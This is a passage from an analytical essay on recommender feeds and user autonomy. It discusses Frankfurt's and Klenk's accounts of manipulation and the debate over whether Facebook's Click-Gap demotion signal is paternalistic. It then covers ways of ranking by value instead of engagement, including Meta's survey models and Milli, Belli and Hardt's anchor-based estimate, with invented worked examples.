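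The answer matters for the two-selves model, in which Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences. In their example, a user sits through nine unwanted items and ends up 4 units worse off. If system 1's pleasure also counts, and is worth more than about 0.44 units per unwanted item, a little under half of what she could have gained elsewhere, the session leaves her better off overall.

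This objection defeats the claim that what people want on reflection is always what they really want, but it does less to weaken the argument about feeds. Arpaly and Schroeder propose instead that a desire is more fully someone's own the better it fits with their other deep desires and beliefs. On this account, an isolated craving is less a person's own than a lifelong passion, but either can produce two hours of viewing, and the log doesn't show which one did.

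Poor self-knowledge is a reason to give people better information about themselves, not to let engagement decide for them. If a platform told a woman that she abandons nine out of ten of the documentaries she saves, she could admit that she doesn't like documentaries or resolve to try harder. She gets no chance to do either when the platform just stops showing them to her.

### What the ranking selects

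Krook and Blockx (2023), in *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement*, use Frankfurt and Dworkin to ask whether what engages people on recommender systems differs from what they want to want. They argue that recommenders may rely on narrow, "voyeuristic" engagement in place of active wanting. They also suggest that these systems may not let users form second-order desires at all, in which case the system could begin to control the user.

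Engagement-based ranking largely ignores second-order desires because the usual formula gives a video the same score whether or not the viewer is glad to want to watch it. Exceptions such as Meta's surveys and X's "not interested" penalty are small parts of large systems.

Most of the evidence is against the much stronger claim that recommenders prevent people from forming second-order desires. People complain about their own feeds, and participants in the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues could say both what they actually wanted to read and what they would ideally read. Autoplay may well give viewers less time to ask themselves whether they want another video, but that would make their second-order desires less effective without removing them.

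Defenders of feeds reply that editors and shops do the same. A tabloid editor picks the front page that will sell, and a supermarket puts sweets by the till. Bonicalzi and colleagues stress that nobody chooses free of influence, and that autonomy cannot require anyone to. If offering people what they respond to is enough to harm autonomy, most commerce harms it too.

Feeds target people's impulses more precisely than newspapers or sweets by the till do. A newspaper editor prints one front page for everybody and can't find out that a particular reader never resists stories about plane crashes. A shop puts its sweets in the same place for every customer, who can learn to look away. A feed adjusts to each person's responses, including ones she has never noticed, and can change what it offers within minutes. This is a difference of degree, so sweets by the till may also weaken some people's self-government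 a little, and a feed with crude personalisation may be no worse than a tabloid.

Bonicalzi and colleagues raise the further difficulty that filtering makes choice possible. Nobody can weigh a thousand posts a day, and a system that removes irrelevant ones leaves people with more attention for the rest. It can also help them reason well by favouring trustworthy sources. Sensible people rely on experts for most of what they believe, and those who insist on doing all their own research are often the easiest to mislead.

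All of this is true, but it defends filtering in general, not filtering for engagement. A librarian also filters, but she starts by asking what the reader is looking for. The objection does show that "weakens" in the argument's conclusion needs a comparison. A feed ranked by engagement probably helps most people act on desires they endorse more than a random selection from everything on YouTube would (random articles did worst in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues), but it may well help them less than a feed that gave real weight to what they say they want. This is one reason to accept the view in *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* that the effects of digital experiences on autonomy are neither straightforward nor consistent.

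### Seeing the influence and resisting it

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. They count an influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her. They think online manipulation can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy.

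Hiddenness matters because people can take an influence into account only if they know about it. If a salesman openly offers a discount, the customer can weigh it against her other reasons, and the decision remains hers. Even a robber's victim understands what is happening and decides to hand over his wallet. A hidden influence bypasses this process, so a person acts for reasons she thinks are her own but someone else arranged.

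Feeds are only partly hidden in this sense. Most users know that an algorithm picks the posts, but they don't know why a particular video appeared when it did or which of their past pauses led to it, and they could hardly find out. Autoplay and infinite scroll, by contrast, are visible to users. They may pressure people, but they are not clearly manipulative on the hidden-influence account.

#### Users who chose the app

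Choosing to use an app doesn't show that a user endorses every part of it, any more than a commuter who takes the only train endorses the delays. The objection that people who dislike the influence can close the app, and that nobody made them install it, has some force, because the decision to open an app is often more deliberate than anything that happens inside it. But in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user keeps opening the app until her gain has shrunk to nothing, so her choice shows only that the whole package is no worse for her than going without. Many people also open an app because their friends are there, which is little evidence of whether they approve of its ranking.

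#### Influence in plain view

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. He imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up feeling against the other side. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke an emotional reaction in her, and she still grows more resentful of the media and the Left. It seems natural to say that they manipulate her, even though she knows what they are doing.

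Klenk also objects to what the hidden-influence account implies. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it, so whether someone is a manipulator depends partly on how alert the target is. Teaching the public to recognise the tactics could then eliminate manipulation even if the people using them didn't change their behaviour.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that Marianne faces an ordinary temptation. If she can resist it but doesn't, she has given in to bad reasons, and if she can't, the influence is closer to coercion. This reply preserves the definition, but "coercion" is an odd word for the influence of a timeline that nobody forces her to read.

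Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates another person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons for it. We can test a notification by asking whether its designers would have sent it even if it gave users no reason to open the app. If the answer is yes, the notification is manipulative. (Klenk's text at one point says it is manipulative if the answer is "no", which must be a slip, because that contradicts his definition.) A notification that a friend has asked a question might pass this test, while one sent only to increase daily visits would fail.

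The account fits engagement optimisation very well, but it may be too broad, because it also covers any seller who just wants to sell. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. Parents often manipulate small children, for example. With a definition this broad, however, calling a feed manipulative no longer settles whether it harms anyone's autonomy.

#### An optimiser without intentions

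A ranking model multiplies weights by probabilities and has no intentions, unlike a manipulator. This is a serious problem for calling ranking manipulative on the hidden-influence account, which requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. It is doubtful that anyone at a platform intends this for any particular video.

One reply is that the intentions belong to the people who choose the target and the weights. They may never think about an individual user, but they aim for engagement, and if they don't care how they get it, Klenk's definition applies to them. Another reply is that the system itself is an agent of a sort. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020), on research at the University of Bristol, describes recommenders as goal-driven and not neutral about what users choose. Klenk thinks that machines unable to grasp what a reason is could not aim to reveal reasons, so all their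 influence might be careless. This is less convincing, because something that cannot care, such as a river, can't be careless in the ordinary sense. His remark also predates today's language models, although it still fits a system that only adds up predicted clicks.

The most important reply is that people can lose self-government without being manipulated. Frankfurt's unwilling addict acts on a craving he doesn't want to act on, and the drug has no intentions. Whether "manipulation" is the right word affects whom to blame and perhaps what the law should forbid, but it doesn't change the position of a user who keeps acting on desires she disowns.

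### Four users of one video app

A nurse comes home from a night shift, watches two hours of videos of dogs on skateboards, and is content with that the next day. The feed has not harmed her autonomy. The videos are trivial, but on Frankfurt's theory it doesn't matter what a desire is for, and an externalist can agree that a tired person has good reason to watch them.

The only doubt is whether she could have stopped. Suppose that one evening she knows she has to be up at five the next morning. If she turns the app off, she controls her own viewing. If she can't, then on all the other evenings she was like the willing addict, and her viewing matched what she endorsed only by luck. The platform can't tell from an ordinary evening which is true, and she may not know either.

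Even if a man regrets every evening he spends watching his feed, regret alone is weak evidence that he resembles the unwilling addict. By the time he feels it, the pleasure is over and only the drawbacks remain, and people also regret late nights at parties that they would happily attend again. His behaviour beforehand is better evidence. If he sincerely sets a limit of half an hour and overruns it night after night, the feed is helping him act on a desire that he has tried to defeat. At those times he fails to govern himself, and a company that profits from the failure is partly responsible for it.

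The size of that share depends on what he would have done otherwise. If he would have lost the same hours to television, the feed has exploited a weakness but not made it worse. If he had no such trouble before, or has none with a chronological feed, the case against the ranking is much stronger. On the hidden-influence account, nobody has manipulated him, since he knows exactly what is going on. Klenk would probably say that the company has manipulated him, though both accounts can agree that he isn't in control.

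The hardest case is the woman whose feed has shifted her taste from gardening videos to celebrity quarrels, and who now endorses the change. So far only simulations have shown a recommender learning to shift tastes because doing so increases engagement, but the question of principle doesn't depend on how common this is. On a purely internalist view, she is as autonomous as the nurse, because she acts on a desire she is happy to have.

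The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case to show that sincerely endorsing your values isn't enough to make you autonomous. Ann is a hard-working scholar by conviction, while Beth is more easy-going until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her long hours as sincerely as Ann does, yet most people feel that only Ann's devotion is her own. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that internalists usually have to accept that people like Beth are autonomous.

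Theories on which a desire's history matters avoid this result. Dworkin would ask whether the feed had subverted the gardener's reflection. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. So someone could tell her that the system had shown her five quarrels, giving up clicks at the time, because this would make her click more later, and see whether she minded.

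This test has two weaknesses. First, the feed has already changed the woman who answers, and a thorough enough change would alter her answer too. Second, people don't oversee how any of their tastes form. Derk Pereboom has argued that it is hard to say, without being arbitrary, why some causes undermine autonomy and others are just part of growing up. A friend who drags someone to the opera five times until she loves it has also changed her preferences.

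The gardener's situation is worse than the opera lover's in two ways. Her feed now contains little except quarrels, so she has little to compare them with when she endorses them. Bonicalzi and colleagues regard such narrowing as a threat to critical thinking in its own right. They also warn that a recommender can change a person's idea of who she is by repeatedly treating her as a member of some category. She might come to think of herself as a fan of celebrity gossip partly because the recommender classifies her as one. A fair test would be to tell the gardener what had happened and fill her feed with gardening again for a few weeks. If she still preferred the quarrels, it would be hard to deny that the taste was hers.

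The last user is recovering from an eating disorder and keeps seeing weight-loss videos. She doesn't search for them or like them, but they hold her attention, and viewing time is enough for the system to send more. The feed exploits a specific vulnerability by appealing to the desire she is working to be free of, and she can't see which of her pauses caused these recommendations.

The closest parallel in the literature on manipulation is a case by Moti Gorin that Klenk discusses. A worker wants his rival for a promotion, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse, so he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness. Klenk counts this as manipulation even though the worker doesn't hide his aim. The video company is less wicked than the worker, because nobody there wants the woman to relapse. But the rival could see what the worker was trying to do and avoid him, and the woman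 can't do that with a feed that also brings her news of her friends.

Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish descriptive autonomy, a person's actual self-government, from normative autonomy, her right to be treated as someone who makes her own choices. Clickbait that an experienced user sees through leaves her descriptive autonomy intact but can still violate her normative autonomy. By the same reasoning, a company that knew its ranking system targeted people's weak points and left it unchanged would wrong a user even if she scrolled past every video it recommended.

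Her case also shows a limit of using endorsement as a test. At the height of her illness she might have welcomed the videos wholeheartedly, and an internalist would then have to say that the feed was serving her autonomy. An externalist can point out that she wasn't responding to the danger to her health, which was a very strong reason to stop watching. This is a good reason to keep both tests, although the externalist one gives other people some say in whether a person's choices count as her own.

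### Autonomy, welfare and addiction

The woman recovering from an eating disorder suffers harm to both her autonomy and her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, and her use may also be compulsive. Public debate tends to conflate these three problems, but each can occur without the others.

Suppose an insurer secretly pays a video site to fill a customer's feed with running videos. The customer takes up running and becomes fitter and happier. He spends no more time on the site than before and isn't addicted to it. But he thinks the idea to run was his own, and he would be indignant to learn where it came from. On the hidden-influence account, this clearly harms his autonomy.

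Suppose a student decides to follow an election count on her phone until dawn, knowing that she has an exam at nine. She does badly but still thinks it was worth it to see history made. The night was bad for her, at least academically, but her autonomy is intact because she knew the risk, could have stopped at any time, stands by her decision and isn't inclined to do it again.

Addiction without either of the other harms is harder to find. The best candidate is a version of Frankfurt's willing addict, such as a retired man who can't stop watching chess videos, has nothing more pressing to do and is delighted with his habit. By Frankfurt's standards he acts on a desire that is fully his own, though his will isn't free. An externalist would object that his self-government is already impaired, because he would carry on even if he had good reason to stop. Clinicians would probably not diagnose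 him with addiction, since they generally look for distress or damage to a person's life. Whether he is a case of pure addiction therefore depends on whether autonomy requires responsiveness to reasons and whether addiction requires harm.

These distinctions affect what a remedy can achieve. A limit on autoplay might help the man who regrets his evenings, but it would do nothing about the insurer's running videos, which don't rely on compulsion. Disclosing who paid for a video would reveal the insurer's role but wouldn't help the man stop scrolling.

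## Facebook's Click-Gap signal and the charge of paternalism

A platform can also show people less of something they keep clicking on, but it then faces the opposite complaint, that it is deciding for adults what they should read. Philosophers have debated this complaint in detail over Click-Gap, a small change to Facebook's ranking.

Rosen and Lyons (2019), two Facebook executives in charge of limiting harmful and low-quality material, announced Click-Gap in *Remove, Reduce, Inform* on 10 April 2019, and it took effect worldwide that day. Facebook removed posts that broke its rules, but it only reduced the spread of "problematic" posts that broke none, such as clickbait. Click-Gap was a new way to find links whose spread should be reduced. People could still post and open these links, but they would rank lower in the feed.

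The name "Click-Gap" refers to the gap between a site's success on Facebook and its standing on the rest of the web. This is different from the engagement–value gap, though the two are connected. Engagement-based ranking shows people more of what gets clicks, but with Click-Gap, Facebook treated a very large number of clicks as suspicious if nothing outside Facebook suggested that the site deserved them. In doing so, it conceded that clicks are weak evidence of what people want.

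### Three descriptions of one signal

Rosen and Lyons explain the signal using the web graph, a map of the internet that shows which sites link to which. Domains with many links in and out are at the centre, and domains with few links are at the edges. Facebook looked for domains that received far more clicks from Facebook than expected from their place on the map.

Meta's published guideline, *Links to Domains and Pages with High "Click-Gap"*, covers websites that get an especially disproportionate share of their visits from Facebook compared with the rest of the internet. Because this comparison uses traffic rather than links, it could give a different result from the web graph. A site that reaches most of its readers through an email newsletter may have few links but many visits from outside Facebook, so it would look suspicious in the web graph but not in the traffic figures.

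The philosopher J. L. A. Donohue (2023), in *Click‑Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, gives the simplest version, defining the gap as the difference between the number of clicks a site gets from inside Facebook and the number it gets from outside. The trade publication Search Engine Journal gives another version in *Facebook Imposes New Limits on Groups, Pages and Admins*, which says the signal compares the number of links from Facebook with a site's link popularity, although the announcement it quotes refers to clicks from Facebook.

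The choice of measure affects which sites Facebook would demote. The table applies all three descriptions to invented monthly figures for an established newspaper, a viral site, and an honest local news site that a former reporter runs for three small towns. The number of sites that link to a domain stands in for its place in the web graph.

| | Newspaper | Viral site | Local news site |
|---|---|---|---|
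| Visits from Facebook | 5,000,000 | 900,000 | 18,000 |
| Visits from elsewhere | 4,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Sites that link to it | 50,000 | 40 | 20 |
| Facebook visits per linking site (announcement) | 100 | 22,500 | 900 |
| Facebook visits per visit from elsewhere (guideline) | 1.25 | 18 | 9 |
| Difference between the two counts (Donohue) | 1,000,000 | 850,000 | 16,000 |

A simple difference would make the newspaper the worst offender just because it is large. Both of Facebook's own descriptions avoid this problem because they are based on whether the Facebook traffic is out of proportion, and under both the viral site is the one flagged. Donohue's version can't be quite what Facebook computes, but her argument doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

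The local site does badly on both proportional measures. Its readers find its stories in the towns' Facebook groups, and few other websites have reason to link to a report on a parish car park. If Facebook demoted every site with more than five Facebook visits per visit from elsewhere, it would demote this one along with the viral site. Raising the limit to ten would spare the local site, but also a viral site with a ratio of eight. No published description gives the actual limit. A mistake would also hurt the former reporter badly, because 90% of her visits come from Facebook and halving those would cut her total by 45%. Donohue accepts that Click-Gap may well favour mainstream media over small and independent publications.

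Click-Gap would also fail to demote a misleading outlet with a large, loyal audience outside Facebook, because the signal doesn't measure accuracy. It applies to whole domains, so it reduces the reach of every article on a demoted site, including careful ones, and misses false articles on respected sites.

Tessa Lyons defended the idea by citing company research that found a site's traffic sources indicate how authoritative it is. Ingram and Collins write in *Facebook's battle against disinformation adds a new weapon* that search engines use similar signs. A link is reasonable evidence of authority because someone at another site chose to make it. Visits from outside Facebook are weaker evidence because they are also clicks, which people can regret. Comparing traffic can show that a site is attractive only inside a feed, but not that readers value it on reflection.

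### Its effect, and whether Meta still uses it

Claims that Click-Gap worked rest on very little evidence. Donohue cites a study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu as some evidence that Click-Gap and related measures slowed the spread of misinformation. But that study came out in 2019, so it could have covered a few months of Click-Gap at most. At the launch, a Facebook employee told reporters that misinformation on the platform had fallen markedly since 2016, but Click-Gap can't have caused that fall because it was only just starting.

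In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) offer an indirect check by tracking American users' engagement with 1,231 popular news domains from January 2017 to December 2020. The share of clicks going to low-quality domains ranged from roughly 20% to 30%. It dropped suddenly in March 2018 and again around March 2020, and rebounded quickly both times. Overall engagement also changed direction in early 2018 and early 2020, close to two known changes in Facebook's ranking. They report no comparable break around April 2019.

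This makes a large, sudden effect on popular news sites unlikely, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. The share of clicks going to low-quality sites fell gradually between 2018 and early 2020, and Click-Gap may have contributed, as may many other things. The sample includes only domains that were among the 1% most viewed on Facebook and already had ratings for both quality and political leaning, so it would probably miss a site that went viral for a month and then vanished.

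Meta probably still uses the Click-Gap signal in 2026. A December 2025 copy of the guideline was marked as the current version, and Meta's undated account of the Facebook feed also lists a signal of this kind. Neither document confirms that the signal is in use in 2026 or gives its current weight.

### The case for calling it paternalism

In *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020) argue that Click-Gap is paternalistic and that Facebook was right to introduce it. It wouldn't count as paternalism, though, under a standard definition by Gerald Dworkin, which requires interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. Castro and colleagues find no interference because Facebook users could still post whatever they wanted and follow whomever they wanted, just as before.

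They think this definition is too narrow, and borrow an example from the philosopher Shane Ryan to show why. A mother knows that her son's first flat has no smoke alarm. He would agree that he ought to get one but wouldn't do it, and he is too proud of his independence to say yes if she offered. She buys one anyway and presents it to him. She hasn't restricted his liberty, yet she does seem to be treating him paternalistically. Castro and colleagues therefore adopt Ryan's definition, which has two conditions:

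- Insensitivity: the paternalist acts irrespective of what he believes the other person's wishes to be.
- Expected improvement: he acts just because he judges that doing so will, or might, advance her welfare, interests, values or good.

*Epistemic* paternalism is expected to improve the person's beliefs. For example, more of her beliefs about a question that interests her might be true, without her beliefs getting worse in any other way. Castro and colleagues define it by beliefs rather than welfare because true beliefs don't always serve a person's welfare. For instance, someone who learns how a film ends before seeing it gains a true belief but is worse off.

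They think Click-Gap meets both conditions. For expected improvement, they cite a post in which Adam Mosseri said that false news makes the world less informed and compared Facebook's responsibility with that of teachers. For insensitivity, they argue that Facebook, like a teacher, would have kept the measure even if it had learned that users didn't want it, because the public and governments were pressing the company to act.

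Their evidence on motive is weak. Mosseri's post is from April 2017, two years before Click-Gap, so it is evidence about Facebook's general campaign against false news and not about this signal. The argument from outside pressure also works against them. If Facebook acted because governments were pressing it to, it did not meet the second condition, which requires that it act *just because* its users would be better informed.

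The first condition is doubtful too, because Facebook said it was responding to users' wishes. Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) groups its demotions by whom they are meant to serve. It lists the comparison with the web graph under people's direct feedback, among measures against spammy content that users had said they disliked. It puts misinformation in a separate group, for content that individual people might want to see but that Facebook considers bad for the community. Demoting that content looks much more like acting regardless of people's wishes. Lyons also told reporters that Click-Gap was aimed at content people don't want to see, and the guideline gives the same reason.

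A company has an obvious motive for describing its decisions this way. But even if Facebook was sincere, a general dislike of spam doesn't show what each user wants for each site. Suppose 90% of the people who see links to a viral site would rather not see them, and 10% enjoy the site. Demoting it for everyone follows the wishes of the 90% and overrides those of the 10%. Click-Gap could therefore be insensitive towards some users and not others, so there may be no single answer to whether it is paternalistic.

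### Who could reasonably object

Castro and colleagues ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject how Facebook treated them, an approach inspired by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. They don't think calling the company's conduct paternalistic settles whether it was wrong. They illustrate their approach with two earlier decisions Facebook made without consulting its users. In 2018 it stopped apps from reading people's event listings until it could impose stricter rules. This was a nuisance, but it protected other people's private information, and nobody had strong grounds for complaint. In 2012 it hid either cheerful or gloomy posts from some of 689,003 users for a week to see whether their moods would change. These users could reasonably object because Facebook had experimented on them without their knowledge.

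Castro and colleagues hold that Click-Gap affects readers without using them, since it would work just as well if those who want fake news weren't there. They add that it supports readers' autonomy, because most people want accurate beliefs and would not endorse a belief if they knew it came from a false story posing as news. They also think publishers of fake news have little to complain about, since they may still post and can promote their cause by honest means. Against the publishers' complaint, they weigh the harm to people who fall ill because false stories put others off vaccines.

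This is a persuasive defence of demoting fake news, but Click-Gap demotes sites with lopsided traffic, which may not publish fake news. Castro and colleagues consider only two groups who might object, ordinary users and purveyors of fake news, which leaves out the former reporter and her readers. She has deceived nobody, and a reader who misses her story about a contaminated well is worse informed. Whether she could reasonably reject the policy depends on how often Facebook makes such mistakes and whether she can get one corrected. If nearly all the demoted sites are bad and she can appeal, her complaint is probably outweighed. Neither the announcement nor the philosophers' paper gives an error rate.

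The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Castro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chiou and Tucker, which found that sharing of fake news on Facebook fell by about 75% after the company banned it from advertisements. But that ban is a different and stronger measure than ranking posts lower in the feed. Castro and colleagues also stress that Click-Gap is too gentle to change the mind of a committed opponent of vaccines, and concede that this may limit what such measures achieve. Click-Gap could still help people who haven't made up their minds.

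### Donohue's objection to the definition

Donohue agrees that Facebook did nothing wrong in adopting Click-Gap, but thinks the word "paternalism" leads people to ask the wrong question. She imagines a version of Meta with a powerful ethics committee. The engineers propose Click-Gap, and the committee notices that it would be paternalistic, because its purpose is to improve what users believe regardless of their preferences. The easiest way for the company to avoid the charge would be to stop caring about its users and make the same change purely for profit. Donohue calls this absurd advice, since we should want technology companies to care more about their users.

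She adds that the real Meta has probably escaped the charge in this way. It is very unlikely to have adopted Click-Gap only for its users' benefit, and if profit was also a motive, the second condition fails.

Her example shows that the definition is a poor guide for a company deciding what to do, but not that it is wrong. Similarly, someone lies only if she means to deceive, so a person who never bothers to find out what is true may avoid lying, but nobody takes this as a recommendation not to bother. The imaginary committee could more sensibly let users decline the change, an option Donohue mentions but doesn't pursue. The company would then no longer be acting irrespective of their wishes.

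Castro and colleagues could also reply that a company needn't avoid paternalism when it is justified. Donohue answers that paternalism, if ever justified, requires a relationship like that between a parent and a child, and that Meta isn't its users' carer. She also asks why anyone should work out whether a measure is paternalistic if the answer makes no difference to whether it is right. Her second point is hard to reject, and Castro and colleagues nearly concede it when they conclude that the important question is how such measures relate to well-being, autonomy and freedom, not whether they are paternalistic.

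### Whose decision the ordering of a feed is

According to Donohue, paternalism bothers us because one person makes a decision that belongs to another. If a mother makes her young son wear a coat in freezing weather, few people would object. If she insists that the coat be blue when he would prefer red, she seems overbearing, even if she sincerely believes that blue is better for him. Her concern for his good and her disregard for his wishes are the same in both cases, but the colour is normally his to choose. Donohue calls the decisions that properly belong to a person that person's "sphere of legitimate agency", an idea she takes largely from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin.

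On this view, whether a company has overstepped doesn't depend on its motives. This is an advantage, because outsiders can seldom find out what those motives were. The view also shows a limit of the argument that Click-Gap supports autonomy. A platform that showed someone only true statements might leave her with more beliefs she could endorse, but it could still wrong her by deciding which opinions she can come across.

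Donohue thinks control over the ordering of Facebook's feed properly belongs to the company, its users and society together, and gives three tentative reasons. First, about seven in ten American adults used Facebook in 2021, and society has a claim to take part in decisions that affect so many people's beliefs. Second, users depend on Facebook for things they can't get elsewhere, such as contact with certain friends. Third, the company changed the service after users had joined it and helped make it successful.

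These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Facebook's size supports a claim by the public as a whole, which a legislature could exercise, but it doesn't give any single user a say over her own feed. Her dependence on the service better supports an individual claim, because it means she can't simply leave. The appeal to her contributions is the weakest as it stands. Loyal readers also help make a newspaper successful, but they don't get a vote on the design of its front page. Facebook's users have a somewhat better claim because they write much of what the feed contains, but it doesn't follow that what they are owed is control over the ranking.

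Donohue suggests that users may be owed more control, perhaps including the right to opt out of changes such as Click-Gap. She doubts that they have a strict right to this, because nobody is entitled to the ranking as it stood on 9 April 2019, and because letting people opt out could defeat a measure meant to reduce misinformation.

The first doubt counts against a right to the *old* ranking, but a user could ask to choose between rankings without claiming that any of them is natural. How much the second doubt matters depends on who would be harmed. A user who opts back in to celebrity clickbait wastes mainly his own time, and overruling him for his own good is what critics of paternalism object to. If he opts back in to false stories about vaccines and passes them on, other people may fall ill, and protecting them isn't paternalism on any of these definitions. Click-Gap can't separate the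 two cases, because it detects neither clickbait nor falsehood. A platform would need a different signal to offer an opt-out for material that is only low-quality and refuse one for material that fact-checkers have found to be false and dangerous.

Donohue concludes that users have no complaint against Click-Gap in particular, but do have one about the feed in general, because Meta gives them too little individual control and no collective say. She doesn't single out Click-Gap for being introduced without consulting users, because Facebook hadn't asked them about the ranking it modified either. She argues that the original choice to rank by predicted clicks and comments needed their agreement just as much as the correction did.

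## Ranking by something other than engagement

Click-Gap lowered the scores of some links but didn't change what the feed was optimised for overall. A platform could instead try to rank posts by how much people value them. It can't record value directly, so it needs an observable proxy, such as survey answers, complaints or return visits. Each proxy has its own errors, and creators and platforms have a reason to exploit them once a ranking depends on that proxy.

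### Predicting survey answers

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, that learns from surveys as well as from likes and watch time. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks randomly chosen users in the feed to rate from one to five how well a video matches their interests. As with its "worth your time" surveys, Meta then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

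The main difficulty is that platforms get so few answers. Suppose a platform asks about one view in 10,000. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would get the question once every 50 days, so the platform could learn very little about her from her own answers and would have to generalise from other people's. Meta (2026), which calls the answers "extremely sparse", does this with a "Perception Layer", a part of the model that takes the existing predictions of users' actions as extra inputs. The model might learn, for example, that people tend to give low marks to videos that they watch for a long time but never share.

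Sparse data also pull a model's predictions toward the average. In the earlier example of two posts about a city budget, the chance of a "worth your time" answer was 0.60 for the sober article and 0.15 for the teasing headline, and a survey weight of two thirds was enough to give them equal scores. With little data, the model will predict values closer together, say 0.45 and 0.35, and the weight then has to reach 3 to make the scores equal. A platform that adds a survey term with a modest weight may therefore change its feed much less than its announcement suggests.

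Meta says the new model shows people more niche, high-quality videos and has increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026), an article for marketers, reports that the older signals identified what users wanted to see with 48.3% precision, and the new model with 63.2%. Precision here is the share of videos selected as matching a user's interests that actually match them. These are Meta's own results, and predicting survey answers better doesn't prove that people are better off. Still, the extra niche videos fit the model of Besbes and colleagues, in which a platform that maximises engagement never finds the fans of niche items. If Meta had been making that mistake, correcting it could well have increased both engagement and value to users.

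The wording of the question limits what the answers can correct. The woman whose feed has shifted her taste from gardening to celebrity quarrels would truthfully say that the quarrels match her interests. Someone who wishes she didn't have an interest might also say that posts about it match her interests. Meta's older question, whether a post was worth the user's time, comes closer to asking what she values on reflection. Neither question detects a preference shift. To detect one, a platform would need some comparison with her earlier tastes, such as the trust-region penalty of Carroll and colleagues.

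A survey is harder to game than a click because people answer it after seeing the video. But the ranking mostly uses answers predicted by a model, and creators can try to game those predictions. If videos with calm narration usually get good marks, creators can add calm narration to bad videos, and the model will overrate them until enough people have answered questions about them. The platform therefore has to keep surveying users.

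### One signal the platform trusts

A platform can also estimate value without surveys if it has at least one signal whose meaning it trusts. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter's notifications, which recommended tweets to users. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated from a user's behaviour how likely she was to value each notification. The signal they trusted was the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification she values. They called it the anchor because it ties the other signals to value.

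Suppose, with invented numbers, that Twitter sends a million recommended notifications, and that users value half of them and click on 200,000. Twitter also has records of notifications it sent at random, and the researchers assume that users valued none of those. If users clicked on 12% of the random notifications, they presumably also click on about 12% of the 500,000 recommended ones they don't value, which is 60,000. The other 140,000 clicks are on notifications they do value, so users value 70% of the recommended notifications they click on.

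The anchor can also be used to estimate how often other actions indicate value. Say that users pressed "See less often" after 2,400 of the clicks. By assumption, all of these presses followed the 60,000 clicks on unwanted notifications, so users pressed the button after 4% of those clicks. Now suppose that 20,000 clicks led to a reply, and that 56 of the repliers also pressed the button. If dissatisfied repliers press it at the same 4% rate, there were 1,400 of them, or 7% of all repliers. The other 93% valued the notification.

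The calculation goes wrong if it ignores that people are more likely to press the button after clicking, probably because they need to see the tweet before judging it. If people who don't click press it on 1.5% of unwanted notifications, the overall rate is 1.8%. Using that overall rate for clicks would imply that about 133,000 of the 200,000 were unwanted, and that clicking is a sign of *not* valuing a notification. Milli, Belli and Hardt got this kind of result from real data until their model included the connection between clicking and pressing the button. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each action. With no information, it would be 0.5.

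| Action | Ignoring the connection | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watch a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Open a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stay on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Unlike a list of hand-chosen weights, this method has the advantage that it can learn what combinations of actions mean. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value when the user had opened it from a notification on the phone's home screen (0.906), but not when she clicked on a notification while already using the app (0.641). Engineers can also refit the model when habits change. For example, watching a video was presumably weaker evidence of value once Twitter began to play videos automatically.

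The high figure for replies is doubtful, however, because Epstein and colleagues found that people's replies on X hardly matched their values. The two studies measured different things, but the anchor could also have skewed the model's estimate. The model assumes that dissatisfied people press the button equally often whatever else they did after clicking. Someone who replies in anger may be too absorbed in the argument to press it, so not pressing the button is much weaker evidence of satisfaction than pressing it is of dissatisfaction. If dissatisfied repliers press it only 1% of the time, the 56 presses in the example represent 5,600 people, and the share of unwanted replies rises from 7% to 28%.

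Milli, Belli and Hardt do not report testing a feed or a set of notifications ranked by their measure. They deliberately gave no engagement figures, reasoning that nobody should judge a measure of value by the engagement it is supposed to replace. Their reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't show whether users would have preferred the feed or notifications ranked this way. The researchers suggest comparing the measure with survey answers and checking whether more people complain or leave once a platform uses it. A platform should also watch for organised groups that press the button on tweets by people they want to silence.

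### Clicks that end in disappointment

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller change, which the team tested on a live service. The paper distinguishes two states between interest and lack of interest. Hesitation is uncertainty about whether an item is worth the time, and tolerance follows when someone continues with an item they turn out not to want. Most systems record both as clicks, and so count them as successes.

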